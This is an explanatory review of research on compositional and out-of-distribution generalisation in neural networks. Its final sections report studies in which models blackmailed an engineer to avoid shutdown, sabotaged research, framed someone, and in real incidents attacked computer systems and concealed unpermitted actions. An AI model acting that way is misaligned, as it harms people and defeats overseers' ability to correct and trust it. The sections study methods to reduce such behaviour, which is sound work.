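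where a routing function sets the weights pᵢ(x). With hard routing, only the selected modules run. With soft routing they all run, which takes more computation but allows ordinary training by gradient descent. Large language models increasingly include layers of this general kind, called mixtures of experts, as an efficient way to add capacity.

A network behaves modularly if it applies the same procedure wherever the same subproblem occurs, but a modular structure does not guarantee this. In Salatiello's example, a network that has seen white spheres and red cubes labels a white cube correctly by using one component for colour and another for shape. A network with separate modules may fail to do this if every module has learned a bit of everything. Schott and colleagues called some image networks "fairly modular" even though these had no built-in modules for the factors they reported.

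Csordás and colleagues, whose work Salatiello reviews, looked for modules inside ordinary networks by searching for weights they could switch off without harming a particular subtask. They found subnetworks for specific subtasks, but the networks did not reuse these subnetworks when the same rule appeared in a different combination.

### A world of sparse mechanisms

Goyal and Bengio base their case for modularity on the hypothesis that the world consists of mechanisms that work mostly independently and interact sparsely. They give the example of balls bouncing around a box, where a prediction has to combine information about several balls only when they collide. If the world is like this, a learner built the same way could adapt to a change by adjusting a few of its parts.

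Suppose such a learner models ten kinds of weather and ten ways of travelling to work, and the weather affects how people travel. A table of how often each kind of weather occurs has 9 free numbers, because the ten frequencies must add up to 1. Ten more tables, showing how people travel in each kind of weather, have 9 free numbers each, or 90 in total. If the learner moves to a rainier city where people respond to the weather in the same way, only the first 9 numbers change, so it can keep the other 90.

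The learner could instead have stored how often people use each kind of transport and what the weather is like when they do. Those tables also have 99 free numbers and describe the first city equally well, but after the move nearly all of them are wrong. The saving depends on dividing the problem along the lines of cause and effect. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that there could be a huge number of ways to divide knowledge into modules, and they propose causal structure as the guide. Their programme includes several related biases:

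- High-level variables, such as objects and their properties, act as causes and effects, and people can usually name them.
- A change in distribution usually starts with an intervention on one or a few of these variables.
- Knowledge consists of general rules that apply to many different objects.
- Each rule involves only a few variables.
- The chains of cause and effect needed for learning or explanation are short, even if the events in them are far apart in time.
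- Processing depends on context, so goals and expectations influence how the learner interprets its senses.

They also suggest that a learner should learn at several speeds, slowly for the stable features of the world and quickly for the changeable ones. They call it an open question how to build all of this into a single system.

### Counting parts instead of combinations

Suppose an input has ten parts, each with ten possible values. There are 10¹⁰ combinations, and a learner that treats them as unrelated has to see every one. Now suppose the answer is a sum of ten contributions, one from each part, so there are 100 contributions to learn. Nine are redundant, because adding a constant to one part's contributions and subtracting it from another's leaves every sum unchanged. So 91 well-chosen examples without noise determine the answers for all 10¹⁰ combinations. With twenty parts there are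 10²⁰ combinations, but 181 examples are enough.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, derive a similar result for neural networks, using a simplified model in which a network's output is a linear function of its weights. For a monolithic network (one without separate modules), the number of free parameters in the function to be learned grows roughly as Ω²ᵐ, where m is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. When they fitted the model to experiments, Ω was 1.57, which gives about 8,300 free parameters for m = 10 and about 69 million for m = 20. The number of training examples needed also grows exponentially with m.

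In the modular version, each module receives only a small number, b, of weighted sums of the inputs, and the network adds the modules' outputs. If the true function has the same form, the exponent contains b instead of m, so the exponential growth with m disappears.

Boopathy and colleagues describe the number of examples needed as independent of m, which is too strong for large m. Their proof assumes that the model has more than mb parameters, and the result requires more examples than parameters if there is one output. The number of examples must therefore eventually grow in proportion to m, as it does in the counting example. This is still far slower than exponential growth, but most of the improvement comes from assuming that the true function is a sum of simple parts, an assumption built into the modular learner but not the monolithic one.

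Depth gives ordinary networks a similar advantage in size. Salatiello describes a result by Poggio and colleagues about functions that combine their inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. To approximate such a function of eight inputs with an error of 0.1, under the weakest smoothness assumption, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of 10⁸ units, while a deep network whose connections follow the same pairing needs about 700, ignoring constants.

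### Sine waves and joined photographs

Boopathy and colleagues tested their theory on sums of sine waves, with each module of the true function varying along a single direction in the input space. The inputs had two to nine dimensions. With ordinary training from random weights, the modular network did worse than the monolithic one because training did not reliably find the right directions.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a search before training. It looks for directions along which a simple model can fit the data with small weights. They reasoned that fitting along the wrong directions takes larger weights. The directions it found were close to the true ones, and the modular network then needed fewer examples than either of the others. The number of examples needed still rose with the dimension, which they attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks on high-dimensional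 inputs.

They also joined several CIFAR-10 photographs into one input and asked for the class of each. Six photographs can show a million combinations of classes. In one version, the test set contained only combinations that had not occurred in training. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

| Network | No combinations excluded | Only new combinations at test |
|---|---|---|
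| Monolithic | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Modular, random starting weights | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| Modular, starting weights from the search | 50.5 | 49.9 |

The modular networks were more accurate, but new combinations hardly reduced any network's accuracy on this task. When no combinations were excluded, about 63 per cent of those in the test set should have occurred among the million training examples. Removing all of them from training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point for every network, including the monolithic one. The modules seem to have helped by classifying photographs better in general. They also shared a single set of weights, so a photograph in any position helped to train the same classifier. Sharing weights assumes that all six subtasks are the same, which was exactly true here, but a designer would have to know that to make the assumption.

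### Modules that training has to find

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie compared learned modules with correctly assigned ones in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022). They generated the data for each task from between 2 and 32 known rules. In the simplest tasks, the input was a pair of numbers and a label for the rule to apply. If one rule is x₁ + 2x₂ and another is 3x₁ − x₂, the pair (1, 2) gives 5 under the first and 1 under the second. In other tasks, the input was a sequence, and the rule could change at every step.

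| System | How it assigns rules to modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | it has a single network |
| Modular | training determines the assignment, using the whole input |
| Modular-op | training determines the assignment, using only the rule's label |
| GT-Modular | the researchers give each rule its own module |

Every modular system had as many modules as there were rules. The researchers trained about 20,000 models, using fresh data at every step so that no model could run out of training data.

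They looked for two kinds of failure. Collapse means that some modules go unused. With R equally common rules, one of their measures is

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module).

Poor specialisation means that the choice of module has little to do with the rule. One measure of it is

1 − (information that the active module gives about the rule) / log R.

Suppose a network has four modules for four rules. Two rules have a module each, the other two share a third module, and the fourth module is unused. Collapse is then 1, the worst score. Knowing which module is active gives 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so the specialisation score is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, where 0 is best. If all four modules contribute equally to every rule, collapse is 0 but the specialisation score is 1. Forcing a network to use its modules equally can therefore prevent collapse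 without making the modules specialise.

The system with correctly assigned modules performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. The ordinary modular system outperformed the monolithic one, though often only slightly. It did much worse than the system with correctly assigned modules, and its collapse and specialisation both worsened as the number of rules grew. Routing by the rule's label alone helped somewhat. When there were only a few rules, the monolithic network was about as good as the others and sometimes better.

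Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, the modular system can compute everything that the correctly assigned one can, so the architecture allowed the right solution but training failed to find it. They did not tune the training settings, and better ones might have narrowed the gap. Their out-of-distribution tests also used larger inputs and sequences of different lengths, so the study is better evidence about whether training finds modules than about generalisation to new combinations.

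### Noise that favours separate wiring

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found a way to make modular wiring appear without assigning it. Their networks had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a randomly chosen function of its own input. Ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs in the early layers and separated them again later. When the researchers added noise during training that grew with each unit's activity, as it does in real neurons, the wiring separated into four channels. Noise of a constant size did not have this effect.

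A network that mixes its inputs has to cancel the unwanted part later, and noise makes the cancellation inexact. Suppose an output should equal x₁, and that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. One network passes x₁ through a single unit. Another computes x₁ + x₂ in one unit and x₂ in a second, then subtracts to get 11 − 10 = 1. If the noise in each unit is 10 per cent of its activity, the typical error is 0.1 for the first network and about 1.5 for the second. If the noise is instead a constant 0.1 per unit, the errors are 0.1 and 0.14, so mixing adds much less error.

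Qian and colleagues replaced the noise with a penalty that multiplies each unit's squared activity by its squared outgoing weights, and this also produced separate channels. The penalty worked best with ReLU-type units. In a linear network, even noise proportional to activity did not produce separate channels.

The amount of data needed for the modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs, D. To discover that an output ignores an input, a flexible learner has to see what happens when that input changes slightly, and for this it needs several training points close together. If the range of each input is r neighbourhoods wide, the learner needs more than about

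D · rᴰ

examples. With r = 10, that is 40,000 for four inputs and 6 million for six. A learner that knew the wiring in advance would face separate problems with one input each, and a number of examples of the order of r would be enough. The penalty therefore does not avoid the exponential cost that modularity is supposed to remove.

Finding out which input matters does not have to take this much data. The learner needs it here because it allows every possible wiring and has only a soft preference for separate channels. In the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues on sparse hypotheses, a learner restricted to functions of one feature needs a sample whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Knowing that each output depends on a single input is therefore almost as useful as knowing which one.

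### Modular wiring built in from the start

Qian and colleagues also tested networks with modular wiring from the start, and here the results bear directly on new combinations. The task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²)),

from points where x₁ and x₂ had the same sign. The test points had opposite signs, so each input's values were familiar but the combinations were new. One network processed the inputs in separate channels and then combined the results. Its test error nearly matched its training error, and each channel had learned a square, as the formula requires. A fully connected network fitted the training points but did much worse on the test points. So did a network with the same narrow middle layer as the modular one but no separate channels.

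However, two or three of the 20 modular networks with different random seeds found another solution. In its simplest form, each channel squares its input but keeps the sign, and the final stage ignores the sign of the total. At (0.5, 0.5) the channels give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the output is exp(−1), or 0.37, which is correct. At (0.5, −0.5) they give 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the output is 1 instead of 0.37. This solution fits the training data perfectly and is just as modular as the right one. As in the red-pixel example, no further data from the training distribution could distinguish the two. The modular wiring ruled out many bad solutions but left at least this one, which training usually avoided.

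### A narrow range of depth and connections

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies which architectures lead training to a modular solution. Its small networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so each network draws one picture. The comparison networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures of things such as a skull or a butterfly by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The Picbreeder networks have few connections and contain parts with recognisable roles. Networks trained by gradient descent can draw nearly the same pictures, but usually without such parts.

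To score a network, the researchers changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of non-zero weights that pass this check. It peaked at a different depth for each picture and fell quickly when the network had a few more or fewer layers. The score also depended on which connections the network kept. Removing units that nearly duplicated others gave scores above zero, while three standard methods of removing weights gave zero on every picture, even with the same number of weights left.

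Do and colleagues explain this by estimating what share of all good solutions is compositional. For a picture built from P basic parts, drawn by a network with L layers of W units, they put the share at no more than

W! / ( (W − P)! · W^(P(L−1)) ).

With four parts and three layers, this is about 1 in 10,000 for a width of 8 and 1 in 100,000 for a width of 16. The formula is consistent with the finding that larger networks rarely become modular by themselves. It does not support the paper's further claim that nearly all solutions are compositional in the smallest suitable network. If each part has two inputs, that network has a width of 8, for which the formula gives only about 1 in 10,000.

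The score measures whether a single picture survives small changes to the weights. None of these networks had to draw a new combination of familiar parts, so it is still unknown whether a high score predicts that ability. In one network trained to draw three pictures, the recognisable parts disappeared.

### Who chooses the modules?

The evidence for modules is strongest where someone has already matched them to the task. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained image classifiers on clean images and on images with one of six alterations, such as blur, noise, inverted colours or a quarter turn. They then tested the classifiers on images with two to six alterations at once, using 160 of the 1,950 possible ordered combinations.

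The modular version started with a network trained on clean images. For each alteration, the researchers added a module that converted the network's internal representation of an altered image into its representation of the clean one. If a test image was blurred and inverted, they switched on both modules. The modular network beat ordinary training in nearly every comparison on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 photographs and faces. It also usually beat a method that encourages the network to represent all versions of an image alike. Ordinary training was far better than guessing on pairs of alterations, but rarely on combinations of five or six.

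The comparison favours the modular network, because Mason and colleagues gave only that network information about which alterations each test image had. They also took the main results from one of three random seeds, the one they considered most instructive. With another seed, the modular network did substantially worse on faces, mainly because the procedure had placed the modules between different layers. Placement can make little difference to in-distribution accuracy, so ordinary validation may not reveal the best placement.

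A network whose modules do not match the task can be worse than one with no modules. Suppose each of two modules receives one of two binary inputs, the network adds their outputs, and the true function is x₁ XOR x₂. If the four possible input pairs are equally common, the sum with the lowest mean squared error is one half for every pair, which is no better than guessing, and more data will not improve it. Adding a final stage that processes the sum, as Qian and colleagues did, allows the network to represent XOR, but also more wrong functions that fit the training data, like the one some of their networks learned.

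Salatiello nevertheless argues that modularity should be a core principle for designing AI systems, pointing to its success in engineering and its presence in brains and other biological systems. The review also cites the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to build specialised modules, but the theorem does not support this, because modular networks do no better than any others on average over all possible functions. The biological examples are more relevant, since they suggest that many problems organisms face can be divided into parts. They do not show how to divide a new problem, although Salatiello hopes that the brain's own divisions will provide some of the parts.

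According to the same review, modular networks have achieved strong compositional generalisation only when designers knew the structure of the task and could assign the modules accordingly. Bahdanau and colleagues found that modules that each handle a group of related subtasks can do better than the more obvious choice of one module per subtask, probably because they can use what the subtasks have in common.

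## Can more or more varied data replace built-in assumptions?

Modular designs work best when someone already knows how the task divides into parts. The alternative is to build in very few assumptions and have a general-purpose network learn the structure from a large amount of data.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for replacing built-in assumptions is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of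 words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Sutton argues that researchers keep adding built-in knowledge because it always helps in the short term. He says it later stops helping and can even hold back progress, while computation keeps getting cheaper. He includes simple ideas about space, objects and symmetries among the things designers should stop building in, and these cover many of the biases proposed for distribution shift.

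But the games provide little evidence about distribution shift, because the rules of Go are the same in training and in a match, and a program that plays against itself can generate as many new positions as it needs. Sutton also acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecular experiments, the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with computation.

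More data can remove particular shifts. If a developer adds enough night photographs to the training set, images from a night camera are no longer outside the classifier's training distribution, and the ordinary guarantee covers them. But this doesn't explain what the classifier will do with inputs that are still missing. Some always will be, because the number of possible combinations multiplies with every factor of variation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, counted which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Most of the pairs they examined never occurred, and plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent.

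### More images or more combinations?

Uselis and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of more images from the effect of more varied ones. They considered two properties at a time, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values, which gives n² combinations. They trained the network on nk of these, with each value appearing in exactly k, and tested it on the other n(n − k). With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, eight combinations are for training and eight for testing. Each combination can have many images, because other properties such as position and angle also vary. With eight positions and twelve angles, the eight training combinations give 768 different images.

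They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to name both properties. They deliberately made the test easy to pass, for instance by choosing the version of each network that did best on the test combinations. Even so, with n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. Accuracy at recognising coloured MNIST digits fell by about 78 per cent. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3 to 17 per cent.

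The researchers then used four times as many images without adding any combinations, and accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the experiment used k = 1. If every 3 is red, every 5 is green and every 7 is blue, colour predicts the digit as well as shape does, as in the example of the cats and their sofas. A network that used colour to predict both labels would get every colour right and every digit wrong on the new combinations. The experiment confirms that more data of the same kind cannot distinguish a colour rule from a shape rule, but it doesn't show that more data is useless when the training combinations do determine the rule.

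Adding combinations was much more effective. Accuracy on new combinations rose when the researchers increased k, and when they increased n while keeping the total number of images fixed. They describe three phases, which depend on the share of the grid used in training.

| Share of combinations in training | What the network's features contain | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | the two properties are hard to read even for a classifier trained on every combination | no better than guessing |
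| About 25–75% | both properties are readable, but the features are only partly additive | 60–80% |
| Above about 75% | both properties are readable and the features are largely additive | above 90% on most datasets |

The boundaries are rough, and the paper's own summary starts the middle phase at 10 per cent instead of 25. The distinction between "readable" and "additive" is the important part. A property is readable if a simple classifier can recover it from the network's features, given examples of every combination. Features are additive if the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each value:

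u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square).

In the middle phase, information about colour and shape is present, but a classifier trained to extract it from familiar combinations may extract it incorrectly from new ones.

### Why two combinations can be enough

Uselis and colleagues prove that a linear classifier needs only two combinations per value to label all the others correctly, if the features are perfectly additive and the vectors for the different values are as independent of one another as possible. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 of the 100 combinations is enough for the classifier to label the other 80 correctly.

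It is easy to see why in a small case. Someone who knows the vectors for a red square, a red circle and a blue circle can work out the one for a blue square:

u(blue, square) = u(red, square) − u(red, circle) + u(blue, circle).

The subtraction leaves the difference between a square and a circle, which is the same for every colour.

The arrangement of the combinations matters as well as their number, because the training combinations have to link all the values together in one chain. Suppose that red and blue occur only with squares and circles, while green and yellow occur only with stars and hearts. Each value still appears in two combinations, but the training data cannot determine whether the difference between the two groups is due to colour or to shape, so the vector for a red star remains unknown.

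The theorem also assumes additive features, which were the hardest thing to obtain in the experiments. Networks trained from scratch developed strongly additive features only after training on more than about three quarters of the grid, which left few combinations to predict. If the same share were necessary with six properties of ten values each, the training set would have to cover 750,000 combinations. Two combinations per value are enough only if the classifier starts with additive features obtained some other way.

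Uselis and colleagues tested several large pretrained networks, including DINOv2 and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. For each value of a property, such as a particular colour, they estimated one vector from two combinations, then used these vectors to label the remaining combinations. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on at least one property. CLIP was better at colours and DINOv2 at shapes, but no model was close to perfect on every property. When the researchers trained more flexible classifiers on the same features, accuracy still rose with the number of combinations in the training data. Pretraining therefore reduced the need to train on many combinations but did not remove it.

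### Learning to combine tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They built families of tasks from M modules, each of which is a matrix of weights Θ. A task selects up to K modules, gives each a strength z between 0.5 and 1, and adds them together to form a small network:

output = Ω · ReLU( Σ zₖ Θₖ x ),

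where x is the input and the matrix Ω is the same for every task. There are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, even before counting the different strengths.

The learner was an ordinary fully connected network with no modules of its own. It received x and a description of the task and had to produce the output. The researchers withheld some tasks from training, in some runs more than 99 per cent of them, and measured how well the network performed on the withheld tasks without further training.

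Performance on the withheld tasks improved with the number of training tasks. The number needed for an R² above 0.95 grew much more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough training tasks, although they have more room to memorise. The results held for a second family of tasks, in which the learner had to act well in a grid world with combined rewards.

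The format of the task description mattered little, whether it was a list of strengths, an instruction in words, a scrambled code or a few examples of correct outputs. With 16 modules and K = 3, R² on new tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six formats, though some needed larger networks.

Redhardt and colleagues explain the success by comparing the size of two solutions. A network that memorised every task would need a number of units that grows exponentially. They prove that a network can instead approximate the whole family to within an error ε using on the order of

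1/√ε + M

units. Going from 16 to 32 modules at most doubles this number, ignoring constants, while the number of ways to choose six modules rises from 8,008 to 906,192. A bias towards simple functions should therefore favour the general solution more and more strongly as the family grows. The proof establishes only that the general solution exists. Redhardt and colleagues say that it is an open question when gradient descent is guaranteed to find it.

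They also found that a linear classifier could recover the active modules from the hidden units of networks that succeeded, and the better it could do so, the better the network handled new tasks. In networks that failed, deeper layers had lost this information even when the input listed the modules explicitly. Four image generators showed a weaker version of the pattern on prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. Recoverability accounted for between 49 and 76 per cent of the variation in success, but this correlation is not evidence that it caused the success.

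### What counts as enough coverage?

Redhardt and colleagues found that scaling works only if the training tasks meet two conditions. Every module must appear somewhere in training, and no group of modules may appear only with one another. They prove that the second condition is necessary by showing that, when it fails, they can construct different task families that agree on all the training tasks. In the experiments, violating either condition harmed performance. Performance also suffered when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

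The second condition explains the most striking result of Uselis and colleagues. When k = 1, each colour occurs with only one shape, so the grid splits into n unconnected pieces. The two studies agree that no amount of data or computation could have helped in this case without a suitable bias.

Coverage in this sense doesn't explain everything. With n = 3 and k = 2, the six training combinations form a single chain, yet the networks still failed on the other three. A plausible reason is that six combinations are easy to memorise, so the general solution is only slightly simpler. Redhardt and colleagues trained their networks on hundreds of tasks or more, and usually gave them a clear description of the modules. The image networks had to learn to extract colour and shape from pixels, a step at which the models tested by Schott and colleagues also went wrong.

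Varied data doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. To fill a grid of colours and shapes, someone must first decide that colour and shape are the properties that matter, and a designer needs much the same knowledge to assign modules. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that for real data the underlying process is mostly unknown, so nobody can say which training distribution would cover it. Scale does allow developers to use this knowledge loosely. A developer who suspects that lighting matters can collect pictures in many kinds of light without specifying how a network should represent lighting.

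### Have web-scale vision models already seen the test?

CLIP does well on benchmarks that researchers designed to be out-of-distribution for networks trained on ImageNet, such as sketches of ImageNet's objects. ImageNet consists mainly of photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, where sketches are common, so its training data may have included sketches like these.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training images resemble the test images (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023). For each test image, they measured how similar the closest ImageNet training image was, then removed every LAION image that was more similar. By this measure, the remaining data was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. A CLIP model trained on this data was less accurate on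 some benchmarks, but its accuracy remained high overall, so near-copies of the test images were not the main explanation for CLIP's performance. They also found that training on a subset of 100 million images, a quarter of the original data, was enough to match the original model on these benchmarks.

Removing the closest matches still leaves many other sketches in the training set. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed whole styles (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They trained CLIP models on either natural photographs or renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and tested each model on the style it had not seen. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise across styles depended on training images in the test style.

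The two results are compatible. A model can recognise a test sketch without having trained on a closely similar picture, but training on sketches helps greatly. The second study is the better test of generalisation to a new domain. It suggests that models trained on web-scale data still have difficulty with new domains, and that this is hard to notice because their training sets contain most of the domains people think to test.

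### What does "out-of-distribution" mean for a language model?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could run these tests because LAION is public. The developers of the leading language models don't publish their training data, so outsiders cannot filter the data, retrain the model or even check whether the data included a test question.

Access to the training data would solve only part of the problem, because a search for the exact words of a question misses paraphrases, translations and worked solutions to nearly identical problems. The strict definition based on the support is of little use because few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. It is more useful to ask whether the answer requires a combination of facts or steps that was absent from training, but language, unlike images of hearts and squares, has no agreed list of factors of variation.

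A model also learns in stages, first by predicting general text, then from example conversations, and then from rewards for good answers. A request to operate a computer may be common in the first stage and absent from the second, so calling it out-of-distribution is meaningful only if one specifies the stage.

Open mathematical problems seem to avoid the difficulty, because no training set can contain a proof that nobody has found. AI systems solved many such problems in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December. These results rule out the simplest sceptical explanation, that the models only repeat memorised answers.

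They don't establish how far the proofs were from the training data. A new proof can be a new combination of known techniques. That would be impressive compositional generalisation, but not evidence that models can do without training data that covers the parts. It can also be hard for outsiders to check whether the ideas are new. After OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said the company had adopted the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

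A system can also solve a problem once and still have a high risk. About 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and a computer could check the proof. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent, even though almost all attempts fail. A system that generalises badly most of the time can therefore still be useful where a reliable checker exists, but most deployed systems have to act without one.

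### Which training data carry good behaviour to new situations?

There is no reliable checker for a model's conduct. Developers train language models to behave well in situations that the developers can anticipate, and rely on that behaviour extending to others. The AI company Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model working as an email assistant could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated which training data would stop Anthropic's model, Claude, from behaving this way.

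They attribute the failure mainly to a gap in training coverage. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own, using software tools. They think that without relevant training, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as stories about AI often go. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

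The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which it refuses to do wrong. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after this training, averaged over three test scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model refuses | 30 million | 15% |
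| Similar dilemmas, model refuses and reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model helps the user think it through. The model itself faces no dilemma and uses no tools, so these conversations are much less like the test than the refusals are. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data from dilemmas like those in the test. It also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Misbehaviour was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of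 how it should behave.

The comparison resembles the choice between shape and background. A record of refusals fits both the rule "act on these principles" and the rule "refuse when a scenario looks like this one". Explanations of why an action is wrong, given in unfamiliar settings, fit the first rule much better than the second. Kutasov and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the advice teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers, though they say they do not fully understand why several of their methods work.

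Other data that looked nothing like the test also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories of well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit lasted through later training with rewards. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, where the tools were of no use, made the model improve slightly faster on the dilemmas. One would expect this if the lack of variety had let the model link good behaviour to the absence of tools.

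Earlier training can supply a bias that determines what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents that discussed a specification of their intended behaviour, then on examples of good conduct. The examples were consistent with more than one set of values, so two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described.

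The figures in the table probably overstate the benefit in new situations, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and chose the best by its results on these dilemmas. The dilemmas therefore served partly as a validation set, much like the "oracle" in the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The broader audit is better evidence, but it too covers a finite list of failures. A good score can also be misleading if the model was trained on similar dilemmas. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate was near zero, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

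Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team set its new priorities partly because of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

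This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which also found that the most direct kind of training generalised poorly. But it suggests that a method which extends good behaviour from advice to fictional blackmail scenarios has not solved the problem for more capable models in real use. Lindsey adds that the problem may become harder to detect, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

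The most favourable recent evidence concerns failures that developers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Somebody had already worked out how to recognise and score each of these failures, but developers have no such benchmark for a failure they have not yet thought of.
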